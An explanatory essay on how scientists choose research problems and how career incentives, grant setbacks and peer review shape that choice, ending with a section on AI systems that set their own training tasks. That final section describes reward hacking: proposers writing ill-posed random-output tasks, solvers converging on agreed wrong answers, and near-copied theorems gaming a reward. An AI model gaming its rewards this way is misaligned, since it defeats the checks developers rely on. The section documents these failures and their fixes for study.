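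Sensible individual choices could produce this result. Suppose 100 labs can each choose between familiar problems, which a lab has a 50% chance of solving, and unfamiliar ones, which it has a 20% chance of solving. Only 30 familiar problems are left, but there are plenty of unfamiliar ones. If every lab works on a familiar problem, each problem gets three or four labs, and together they solve about 27. If 40 labs move to different unfamiliar problems, on average they solve 8 and the remaining 60 labs solve 22.5 familiar ones, for a total of 30.5.

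However, no lab has a reason to leave the familiar problems. Even if only the first lab to solve a problem gets credit, a lab has about a 27% chance of credit when every lab works on familiar problems, and only a 20% chance if it leaves. Polanyi's helpers would crowd into the same part of the puzzle even while closely watching one another's progress.

The example treats a second solution as worthless, although other scientists often need one before they can trust a result. The study by Rzhetsky and colleagues has a similar limitation, because the most connections aren't necessarily the most useful or reliable ones. Published articles also leave out many failed experiments, so scientists may take more risks than their papers suggest.

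James Evans, a coauthor of the study, thinks universities and funders would have to change what they reward. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), he suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding people instead of projects so that scientists can spread risk across several lines of work. Individual scientists may have good career reasons to be cautious, and advice to be bolder would not change those reasons.

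### What one scientist can learn from the verdicts

A career of ten three-year projects is already far too short to show whether someone chooses problems well, and noisy referees make it even harder to tell. Suppose 21% of a conference's submissions are good, and a committee accepts 70% of the good ones and 10% of the others. Two such committees would each accept about 23% of the papers and disagree on about 23%, which matches the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Other assumptions would also fit, but these are reasonable.

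Now take the two scientists from the earlier calculation, whose choices are good 30% and 50% of the time. The committee would accept

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%

of the first scientist's papers and

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

of the second's. With the same statistical test as before, it would take about 116 papers to tell the two apart, compared with 44 if the scientist could see directly which choices were good. A group that submits five papers a year would need 23 years. An individual student would never get there.

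The field has an advantage because it can pool many judgments of the same paper. If nine such committees judged each paper independently, a majority would favour about 90% of the good papers and only about one in a thousand of the others. Something like this happens as papers move from journal to journal and other laboratories decide whether to use them. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other conferences or journals. Over decades, a field can therefore sort its results fairly well even though each early decision is unreliable.

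Pooling judgments only removes errors that judges make independently. If all nine committees dislike an unusual kind of paper, adding a tenth will not help. Scientists also hear one another's opinions, and many will not spend time checking a result that their colleagues have dismissed. New measurements, rather than another round of reviewing, settled the doubts about Moscow's sapphire.

Scientists can learn more from a referee's reasons than from the verdict. A rejection alone gives a student almost no information about whether to choose a different kind of problem. If the referee explains that someone has already answered the question, or that the measurement can't separate two hypotheses, the student can check the claim. Judgments of importance are harder to check. When a referee calls a result uninteresting, as one did with the high-pressure laser, the author usually can't tell whether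 the problem is bad or just one that few people care about yet.

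## What do career consequences teach, and what do they distort?

A scientist can blame one rejection on bad luck, but someone who keeps choosing problems that come to nothing may run out of grants and eventually out of jobs. These consequences can change which problems a field works on in two ways. One is learning, when a scientist notices what went badly and chooses differently next time. The other is selection, when people who chose one kind of problem leave science while people who chose another kind stay. Selection can change what a field works on even if nobody in it changes their mind, much as a developer can get a better AI agent by testing several variants and keeping the best.

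Publication records can make it hard to tell whether scientists have learned to be cautious or the bold ones have left. Suppose half of a field's 100 scientists prefer bold problems and half prefer safe ones. If 25 of the bold scientists become cautious, a quarter of the field is still bold. If nobody changes but 33 of the bold scientists leave, 17 of the remaining 67 are bold, also about a quarter. The later papers would look much the same in both cases, although nobody has learned anything in the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to follow individual scientists and count those who leave.

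### The cost of changing direction

A pivot is a researcher's move to a topic far from their earlier work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the journals each new paper cited with those its authors had cited before. Across millions of papers, the further the authors had moved, the less impact the new paper had. Patents showed the same pattern, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also applied to scientists who moved because of unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, so struggling scientists' tendency to change topic probably doesn't fully explain it.

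This is good evidence that pivots set careers back, but it doesn't show whether scientists respond by choosing differently or by leaving. The setback is also hard to learn from. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), the likely explanation is that a scientist's expertise, reputation and contacts all belong to the old field. Lost expertise suggests that the new problem was a poor match. But a paper that gets few citations because nobody in the new field knows its author may still have answered a good question.

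Xiang and colleagues looked for a penalty for changing subject at the very start of a career, before people have much reputation to lose. They analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023, and used the language of published abstracts to measure how far each applicant's previous degree was from the programme. They found that 38.5% of applicants wanted to change subject. With grades, demographic characteristics and programme selectivity held constant, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, or 5.3% of the 15.0% baseline.

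That is about one extra rejection for every 125 applications, too few for any applicant to notice or learn from. The average pivot is also modest, roughly the distance from physics to astronomy. Admission can still select, by removing a few people before they have chosen any research problem in the new field.

The penalty seemed to be about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who published in the target field. The difference was statistically significant on both alternative measures of distance, but not on the main one. A letter from such a referee may persuade a committee that the applicant is serious. Applicants with such a referee may also have already worked in the field and be better prepared.

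Among students who enrolled, the average pivoter graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Pivoters did not make up for this with more publications or citations, either on average or among the most successful. Xiang and colleagues can't say that pivoting caused the delay, and they note that the admissions committee had already filtered the students. If it admitted only the most promising pivoters, the penalty for an ordinary applicant would be larger.

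The penalty for switching topics may change over a career. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), Zeng, Shen and colleagues studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references and calculated how often consecutive papers belonged to different topics. The most productive tenth switched less often than average before about the twelfth year of their careers and more often afterward. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less often than average throughout.

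The 3,420 scientists studied are a small and unusually successful part of the 236,884 authors in the records, so anyone who switched early and left physics is missing. This makes the study weak evidence that a young physicist should stay with one topic until established. The study also doesn't show that switching lowers citations. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found that in their own data on physicists, the negative relationship between switching and citations disappeared once they accounted for past success. Successful scientists are less likely to change topic later, presumably because they have less reason to.

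Yang and colleagues measured how far scientists moved between topics as well as how often. Those who changed topic frequently but stayed within closely related areas had the best later records, receiving up to 19% more citations per paper than others. Scientists who abruptly adopted this pattern also improved. Following the same people through a change is better evidence of a choice's effect than comparing different people, although some of them may have changed because they had just come across a good topic.

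Most scientists avoid large changes of research topic. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the first and last eight papers of 14,715 physicists and found that the number of scientists fell exponentially with the size of the change in their interests. Physicists may have learned that large changes hurt their careers. But the sample included only physicists with at least 16 papers, so it may have left out people whose large changes failed.

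Even a correct lesson can go out of date. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before 2012. In 2012, the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, set off a rapid move from older statistical methods to deep neural networks. Researchers who kept to their earlier topics continued to publish more papers than others, but those papers now had less impact. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly.

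For these researchers, the rewards of a stable period may have been a poor guide to what came next. Different rewards can also change at different speeds. Bao and colleagues argue that journals and conferences can accept new ideas faster than funding agencies do, so the same change of topic may win a scientist a publication and lose them a grant. Their results come from one unusually fast change in one field. They also cite evidence that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors, so experience isn't always a handicap in such periods.

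### What a narrow failure does

Scientists who fail usually differ in many ways from those who succeed, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of failure itself. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) addresses this problem by comparing scientists whose applications for an R01, an NIH grant averaging $1.3 million over five years, scored very close to the funding cutoff on either side. All of them had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The 623 who narrowly missed funding and the 561 who narrowly won it had similar records, experience and institutions beforehand.

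Missing the grant made people more likely to leave the NIH system. The year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among those who missed than among those who won. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the system permanently over ten years.

Yet the people who missed and stayed did better. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. They published about as many papers, despite receiving $0.29 million less per person from the NIH in that period. Estimates based on which side of the line a score fell, rather than on who got the money, showed an effect in the same direction, though they were only just significant (p = 0.041 for highly cited papers and 0.046 for average citations).

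The gap could come from learning, if the setback taught people something or made them work harder, or from selection, if the weaker ones gave up. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues removed enough narrow winners to make the losses in both groups equal. They removed those who had published many papers but the fewest highly cited ones, which made the remaining winners look better. The people who had missed still came out ahead, so Wang and colleagues concluded that selection alone probably didn't explain the gap.

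However, the test puts an upper limit on selection only if everyone who would continue after a near miss would also continue after a narrow win. Suppose each group starts with 50 strong and 50 weak researchers. Later, 30 strong and 30 weak winners apply for another grant, as do 40 strong and 8 weak researchers who missed. Removing 12 weak winners leaves 48 people in each group, but 63% of the winners are strong, compared with 83% of those who missed, so the near misses still look better although nobody has improved.

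In this example, strong researchers are more likely to apply again after losing than after winning. That could easily happen in the first few years, while the winners still have money, but is harder to believe over ten years. Wang and colleagues also reached the same conclusion when they counted anyone still publishing as active, which weakens an explanation based only on who reapplies.

A larger replication nevertheless favours selection as the explanation. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, led by Vincent Traag, used data from six funding agencies and found the setback effect again, but not consistently across funders and statistical models. According to the Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, the effect is probably due to who applies again. Unfunded applicants were more likely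 to reapply if their research had gone well in the meantime, so a comparison restricted to people who reapply compares a broad group of funded applicants with a more successful subset of unfunded ones.

Even if some of the improvement came from learning, there is little sign that the applicants learned to choose better problems. Wang and colleagues checked whether those who narrowly missed funding had done more novel work, changed direction, found better-known collaborators or moved to other institutions. They found only a weak tendency to publish on "hot" topics, which didn't explain the gap. Applicants could hardly have learned much about their choice of problem from a narrow miss anyway. Proposals just below the funding line were about as good as those just above it, so applicants who concluded that they had chosen badly were mostly reacting to bad luck.

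The result also doesn't mean that rejection is good for applicants as a group. If 80 of 100 winners and 68 of 100 near misses stayed active and all published equally often, the hit rates above would give the two groups almost the same number of highly cited papers. The extra departures among near misses would cancel most of the gain from their higher hit rate. The Scientist's *Study* describes a separate study by Thijs Bol and colleagues, in which early-career applicants who narrowly missed a grant won about half as much money over the next eight years as those who narrowly won, partly because they were less likely to apply for other funding. Traag's replication also found this Matthew effect, the tendency for early success to bring later success.

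### Why rewarding results discourages risk

Scientists who keep their jobs still have to decide how much risk to take. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists’ Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) used millions of biomedical abstracts to sort papers by the chemicals they connected. Innovative papers introduced a new chemical or connected chemicals that no earlier paper had connected, while conservative papers returned to known connections. Innovative papers were rarer and, once published, more likely to have a high impact. But Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans concluded that the extra reward didn't make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

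Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a paper worth 10 units of credit, and an innovative one has a 50% chance of producing a paper worth 14. The innovative paper is worth more, but the safe project earns more on average, 9 units to 7. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans also found that prizewinners took more of these risks, and they think scientists innovate at all because they occasionally gamble on exceptional impact. Failed attempts leave no abstracts to study, so they had to infer the risk of failure. Papers by people still publishing also can't show whether scientists learned to be cautious or the bold ones left.

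Universities and funders could presumably pay scientists to take more risks. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, used a model from the economics of contracts to explain why they mostly don't. The argument goes as follows:

1. A scientist chooses how risky a project to take on and how hard to work. Other people can't see either choice reliably, so they have to reward the results.
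2. A project without results may have been a bold attempt that failed, or the scientist may have done very little.
3. If failure paid as well as success, scientists would have no financial reason to work hard, so success has to pay more.
4. Hard work on a safe project nearly always produces something to show for it, while hard work on a risky project often doesn't.
5. Scientists who dislike an uncertain income therefore choose safe projects, even when risky ones would advance science faster.

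A small example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose a scientist's satisfaction is the square root of their pay in thousands of dollars, minus 2 if they work hard. A safe project gives a modest result 90% of the time, a risky one gives a major discovery 30% of the time, and neither gives anything without hard work. A modest result pays $100,000 and no result pays $25,000. Working on the safe project then gives an average satisfaction of

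0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 7.5,

compared with 5 for doing nothing. A major discovery would have to pay $400,000 before the risky project was equally attractive.

If the pay for failure rises to $81,000, a major discovery needs to pay only $144,000 to make the two projects equally attractive. But either project then gives a satisfaction of 7.9, while doing nothing gives 9, so the scientist stops working. Larger prizes could persuade scientists to work and take risks again, but they would cost more or make scientists' incomes depend more on luck. Gross and Bergstrom argue that scientists largely set their own rewards, through hiring and peer review, and won't choose a system that makes their lives so precarious.

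This is a model of incentives, so it doesn't require anyone to learn from experience or leave science. It also assumes that others can't tell whether a scientist who failed had worked hard. A supervisor who meets a student every week often can, which may be one reason a good supervisor can support riskier work than a hiring committee that sees only a list of papers.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence that incentives change what scientists do. It compares investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), before and after HHMI appointed its investigators. HHMI, an American charity, funds people instead of specific projects, tolerates early failure and gives scientists a lot of freedom. The NIH reviews its grants on shorter cycles and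 expects the work to follow a plan.

By the study's estimate, the appointment raised the number of papers investigators wrote by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also wrote 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect of people taking larger risks, and they moved into newer lines of research. Because the study followed the same people over time, the change can't simply be due to cautious scientists leaving.

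Tolerance of failure may not fully explain the HHMI investigators' success, because HHMI also funded them generously and may have picked people who were already about to do something original. Choosing proven researchers also partly solves the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model, since HHMI had less reason to worry that they would stop working. It is less clear that the same terms would work for everyone. The protégés of future prizewinners, whose records lagged behind for about ten years, might have benefited from more patience, but nobody could have picked them out from their early citations.

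### How bad habits spread without anyone choosing them

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled a community of labs in which nobody cheats or even tries to publish more. Labs test hypotheses and publish positive results. Those that put less effort into each study get more false positives but can also run more studies. From time to time, a new lab replaces an old one and copies the methods of a lab that has published a lot, with small random changes.

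If W is a lab's chance of detecting a real effect and e is its effort, its chance of a false positive is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

With power W = 0.8, the false positive rate α is 5% for a careful lab with an effort of 75 and 67% for a careless lab with an effort of 1. Suppose one in ten hypotheses is true. Out of 1,000 studies, the careful lab gets 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of its positive results are wrong. The careless lab gets the same 80 true positives but 600 false ones, so 88% are wrong. But the careless lab has more than five times as many positive results to publish, and in the model it also finishes more studies in the same time.

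The careless lab's methods therefore spread, and effort falls with each generation. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication studies to the model, with penalties for labs whose results failed to replicate, the decline slowed but didn't stop. They also reviewed decades of behavioural science and found that statistical power, the W in the model, had hardly improved despite repeated calls for larger studies.

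In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless methods spread because new labs inherit the habits of successful older ones, without any lab learning that carelessness helps. Real students learn from their mentors in a somewhat similar way, and can pick up habits that were good for the mentor's career but not for science. The same process could spread a preference for problems that produce quick papers, although the model covers methods, not problem choice. In the model, the number of publications also decides which labs succeed, whereas real hiring committees read at least some of the papers, which should slow the decline in methods.

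Using AI to write papers may now be putting similar pressure on scientists. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. They found that scientists who wrote papers at least partly with AI published over three times as many articles as other scientists and advanced faster in their careers. They also found that AI tools favoured established areas over new ideas. More productive scientists may have adopted the tools first, so AI may not have caused their higher output or faster advancement. But if committees promote people for the extra papers, both AI use and the narrower range of topics could spread.

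### When competition for credit helps

Ambition can also improve a field's choice of problems. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) pointed out that a field usually does better if some of its members work on approaches that most of them think less promising. If everyone chose the approach most likely to succeed, nobody would work on the alternatives. Scientists who want credit have a reason to work on them, because they would have fewer competitors.

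For example, suppose ten labs want to solve the same problem. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B an independent 30% chance, however many labs try each. The first lab to succeed gets all the credit. Labs using the same method are equally likely to be first, and if both methods work, each is equally likely to succeed first. If all ten labs use A, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit, while a lab that switched to B would have a 21% chance. Labs keep switching until about seven use A and three use B, when each lab has roughly a 7% chance. The chance that at least one lab solves the problem rises from 60% to 72%.

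In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning to defend the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society and earns little credit, so a scientist has little reason to join a crowded race unless they could improve the chance of success. Strevens argues that the custom therefore leads scientists to work roughly where they are most useful, even if it can look unfair to someone who finishes a week late.

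Credit for being first doesn't always spread effort far enough. In the earlier example of 100 labs, it still left every lab on a familiar problem. Scientists also have to estimate the chances of success and see where others are working. A race for credit also rewards speed, which can encourage the careless methods in Smaldino and McElreath's model, especially if a careful lab finishes second.

In the examples behind Kitcher's and Strevens's arguments, scientists also value a small chance of a lot of credit the same as a proportionally larger chance of a little. Gross and Bergstrom's scientists have to make a living, so they prefer the larger chance. A tenured professor can risk running one of the three labs that try method B, but a postdoc whose contract ends next year may choose something safer, even if they agree that somebody should try it.

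## How does an agent that sets its own research tasks get corrected?

A scientist may choose ten problems in a career and wait years for the results of each. An AI system that trains on tasks it sets itself can attempt tens of thousands in a day, and a program scores each attempt within minutes. In the best-known systems the tasks are short programming exercises, but developers have begun to use similar methods for machine learning experiments. The scores are a good test of whether a task makes sense and whether the system can do it, but they provide little information about whether the task was worth doing, except where a person has supplied a goal.

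### One cycle of self-set tasks

The loop has two roles. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and often one language model plays both with different instructions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, described a version that several later systems build on. One cycle, with an invented task, goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one. Suppose it writes a program that reverses a list and adds up the first, third and fifth numbers, along with the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.
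2. A filter runs the program in Python. It rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs on two runs. Here Python returns 12, which becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver sees the program and the input, and tries several times to predict the output. In other tasks it has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
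4. Python acts as the verifier and scores each attempt. If three attempts out of eight give 12, the solve rate p is 0.375.
5. Training makes the solver's correct answers more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write tasks that earn a high reward. In Absolute Zero that reward is 1 − p, here 0.625, but it drops to 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that the filter rejects earns a penalty.

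Zhao and colleagues gave the loop a single starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a coding model with seven billion parameters then rose from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Larger models gained more. The "zero" refers only to the training tasks, since the model had already learned from a lot of human text and code.

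It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning to set better tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward, includes a rerun of Absolute Zero with and without training for the proposer. The average score on three coding benchmarks was 46.6 before training, 55.0 when only the solver was rewarded, and 56.9 when both roles were. On five mathematics benchmarks, rewarding the proposer made little difference (48.0 without and 47.7 with). The solver-only version was run only once, and its tasks still changed during training because both roles use the same model. Even so, most of the gain seems to come from practice on valid tasks rather than from learning which tasks to set.

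R-Zero, another system from 2025, also favours tasks near the solver's current ability, according to *CompassPlay*. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by researchers at Alibaba, added to the loop a library of "skills", each a package of instructions, examples and checks for one kind of task. A controller revises the skills, removes stale ones and creates new ones based on what happens in training. The proposer writes some tasks with a skill and others without, so that new kinds of task can enter. The system raised scores by up to 42.9 points on tool use and 12.0 on logic puzzles, though these gains probably come from models that started out badly suited to the tasks.

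### Rewarding tasks of middling difficulty

The proposer's reward is the part of the loop closest to correcting a choice of problem. A learnability reward is highest for tasks that the solver sometimes solves. A common version, which *No Regrets* (2024) takes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, is

learnability = p(1 − p).

This is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the solver is. The table compares it with the rewards in Absolute Zero and Skill Self-Play.

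| Solve rate p | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 at the extremes | Skill Self-Play: 1 − 2\|p − 0.5\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero therefore pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver can barely do, while the other two aim for the middle.

All three give nothing at the extremes because of how the solver learns. Common training methods count an attempt as good if it scores above the average for attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts fail, none is above average, so the task contributes nothing to the update, as *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) explains. The argument for preferring p = 0.5 among the remaining tasks is weaker. Tzannetos and colleagues proved that tasks at p = 0.5 give the fastest expected improvement in two simple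 settings, but *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* warns that such proofs need strong assumptions.

There is also a practical reason to prefer the middle. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that all G attempts get the same score as

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If a solver attempts a task eight times, the chance that all eight attempts have the same outcome is about 0.8% when the probability of success on each attempt is 0.5, but 43% when it is 0.1. Nearly half the time, a hard but learnable task would look impossible and the solver would learn nothing from it.

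Suppose one research task is to improve a program that sorts photographs of shoes by colour, and another is to improve a program that detects early signs of sepsis in hospital records. If an agent beats the existing program in half of its attempts at each task, both tasks score 0.25, because the formula doesn't account for who needs the result. In terms of Alon's diagram, the reward covers feasibility but not interest.

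### From exercises to experiments

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated tasks that look more like research. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a teacher to suggest 1,000 machine learning topics. For each topic, GPT-5 described a task and named a dataset, and the pipeline looked for the closest match on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing data and models. GPT-5 then wrote a simple starting solution and a script for scoring improvements. Finally, it ran the task from start to finish and repaired or rewrote the code if something broke.

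The search for data eliminated 86 topics, and another 359 produced tasks that never ran properly, which left 555 tasks. GPT-5 made up to 256 attempts at each. Every attempt improved on the starting solution in 31.5% of the tasks, some did in 33.3%, and none did in 35.1%. Cai and colleagues collected about 34,000 attempts, kept 17,000 good ones, and trained smaller models to imitate those.

On MLGym, a set of machine learning tasks written by people, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% higher after training. On a second benchmark, MLAgentBench, the largest model's normalised score rose from 0.126 to 0.420. These results are fairly noisy. The score of 0.420 had a standard deviation of 0.19 over three evaluation runs, and the 8-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.081 on MLGym was not much larger than its standard deviation of 0.066. But scores rose at every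 model size on both benchmarks, and the training tasks overlapped very little with the test tasks.

The models mostly learned better working habits. Before training, they often failed by repeating the same kind of useless edit until they ran out of turns. After training, they usually moved on to something else. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation teaches a model to run and refine experiments but doesn't directly reward exploration or novelty.

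This pipeline drops a topic if it has no dataset or its code won't run, but unlike Absolute Zero, it never trains the proposer, GPT-5, to suggest better ones. The filter also favours questions that already have published data. People decided that a research task should consist of a dataset, a starting solution and a score to beat, and they chose the teacher and the rule for keeping attempts. GPT-5 wrote the scoring scripts as well as the tasks, so a badly designed script could pass the filter as long as it ran and returned a number.

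In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures its error in predicting text it has not seen. The agent saves its changes when they lower the error, according to Karpathy's announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. It can alter the model's design, the training method, the batch size and almost anything else in the training code. A person writes the agent's instructions and sets the goal, the data, the measure of error and the time limit, so the agent chooses only the tactics for reaching that goal.

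An agent can make nearly 100 runs in eight hours, which is impressively fast by human standards. But each run tests one small change and is scored after five minutes, so a change that makes early training worse would score badly even if it produced a better model after a week. A change with no real effect can also score better than the previous version in a single run by chance.

The loop also improves the training code without necessarily improving the agent. If the agent's parameters stay fixed, it can use the record of earlier runs to choose the next change, but its judgment may be no better on another project.

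### Broken tasks and false agreement

A proposer can earn a high reward for a task that only looks hard. For example, a program might print a random digit, and the first digit it prints might be stored as the correct answer. The solver will match that digit about one time in ten by luck. If it matches once in eight attempts, Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer 0.875, more than for a real task that the solver gets right half the time. Huang and colleagues warn that a reward based only on difficulty often leads to such ill-posed or unsolvable tasks.

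Running each program twice catches most of these. A program that returns a different number in one run out of twenty would still pass about 90% of the time.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this kind of check in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained models to predict the output of Python programs, and admitted either only programs that ran and gave the same output twice or everything they could read as a task. They rewarded some solvers for matching Python's output and others for how often their 16 answers agreed with one another, whether or not the answers were right.

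The model started with an accuracy of about 0.14. All three versions with the check reached between 0.67 and 0.71, including those that rewarded agreement, while all four versions without it fell below 0.01. When Pu and colleagues rewarded agreement without the check, the solver soon gave the same wrong answer every time. After roughly 200 training steps, its agreement was almost perfect and its accuracy almost zero. Bad tasks then received higher rewards than good ones, since agreeing is easiest when the task has no clear answer.

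Pu and colleagues conclude that control over which tasks enter training matters more than the design of the reward. Their second experiment suggests this is slightly overstated. It used a small artificial language whose programs always return a single integer, and the model started at about 0.53. Without the check on tasks, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near that level, at 0.50 and 0.58, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18. So rewarding correct answers protected the model when the language ruled out ambiguous outputs. The check on tasks still helped, since all three versions reached at least 0.60 with it.

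When the check let through only a small share of the faulty tasks, the problem was hard to notice from test scores. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind collapsed only when the check let through 40%, and scores on a broader mix of tests held up even longer, so a developer who watched only the broad score would have discovered the problem late.

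Skill Self-Play has a stricter check. The proposer supplies an answer with each task, and the system keeps the task only if that answer is also the most common one among the solver's attempts. This catches many wrong answer keys, but it also discards a good task if the solver keeps making the same mistake, and it can keep a bad one if the proposer and the solver share a mistake. A scientific field could go wrong in a similar way if it refused to consider any question whose answer contradicted what most of its members already believed.

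Many research questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers may use a model judge, a language model that rates results in place of a person. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 150 comparisons designed to see whether length, formatting or tone would mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better response 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With a written list of criteria, it reached 75%, and other models also improved. However, someone has to write those criteria, and a proposer trained against this judge would still have many errors to exploit.

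### Diversity collapse

Self-set tasks can all be valid and moderately hard yet very similar. Their narrowing to a few familiar kinds is called diversity collapse. Yu and colleagues attribute it to models drawing on the outputs to which they already assign the highest probability. Familiar, tidy tasks then appear often and rare ones hardly ever, and further training on these tasks can make the imbalance worse. Biomedical scientists also cluster around familiar molecules, but they have careers to protect, whereas a proposer can drift in the same direction without that incentive.

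Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples, the highest scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. A collection of 175 existing instructions scored 20.0. When the researchers drew on the whole collection to prompt the proposer, the score rose to 29.1, while methods that expanded from a few examples stayed closer to 20. Outside examples can therefore widen the range of tasks considerably. But the score measures differences in meaning, so a thousand pointless questions could still score very well if they were varied.

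More rounds of training don't reliably help. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a mathematics model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on answers it had labelled itself. Later rounds barely improved the model or made it worse, probably because errors in the labels had built up.

Developers have tried several fixes. Absolute Zero shows the proposer earlier tasks and prompts it for something different, ML-AutoResearch lists earlier topics as ones to avoid, and Skill Self-Play reserves part of each round for tasks written without a skill. A novelty check in *CompassPlay* had a clearer measured effect than any of these.

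That check came from an experiment on proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The proposer started from a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward was higher if learning the new proof would change the solver in much the same way as learning the old one. The easiest way to achieve this was to copy the old theorem, and by the 75th round, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies, many differing only in variable names.

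*CompassPlay* then multiplied the reward by

1 − overlap,

where overlap is the share of words and symbols that the two statements have in common. An exact copy now earned nothing, and near-copies fell below 0.5% of the tasks. Novelty was not enough by itself. Compared with a reward for difficulty, a reward for novelty alone led the solver to prove about 8 fewer target theorems on average, while the combined reward led it to prove about 14 more. After 150 rounds the difference was small, with 2,031 theorems for the combined reward and 2,010 for difficulty, out of 3,323. But the combined reward had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing. Each method ran only once.

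### Choosing tasks for what they teach

A solver can learn quite different things from two tasks with the same solve rate. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers problems such as planning and scheduling. An outside program checks that each proposed problem has a best solution and calculates it. The proposer earns more for a problem whose variables and constraints depend on one another in a meaningful way, up to a level that rises as the solver improves. In the paper's own comparison, this reward did better than one based on solve rate. It worked partly because people who understood the subject had written down five features of an informative problem. A supervisor does something similar when explaining what makes an experiment worth running, although few fields could reduce those criteria to five numbers.

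*CompassPlay* used a more general method in its coding experiment. Training on any task changes a model's parameters slightly, in a direction that one can calculate. The system finds this direction for a proposed task and compares it with the average direction for 32 mathematics problems that have known solutions. The proposer never sees those problems. For tasks that the solver sometimes solves, the reward is

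cos(change from the proposed task, change from the reference problems).

It is 1 if the two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. When they point the same way, a little training on the task should also reduce the solver's errors on the reference problems.

This reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's reward. The coding result is more convincing, because each method was run only three times and *CompassPlay*'s mathematics average had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a gain of 2.7 could easily be luck. A full run of *CompassPlay* also took more computing, an average of 95 GPU-hours compared with 71 for Absolute Zero (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor). When both methods had 69 GPU-hours, the lead shrank to about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

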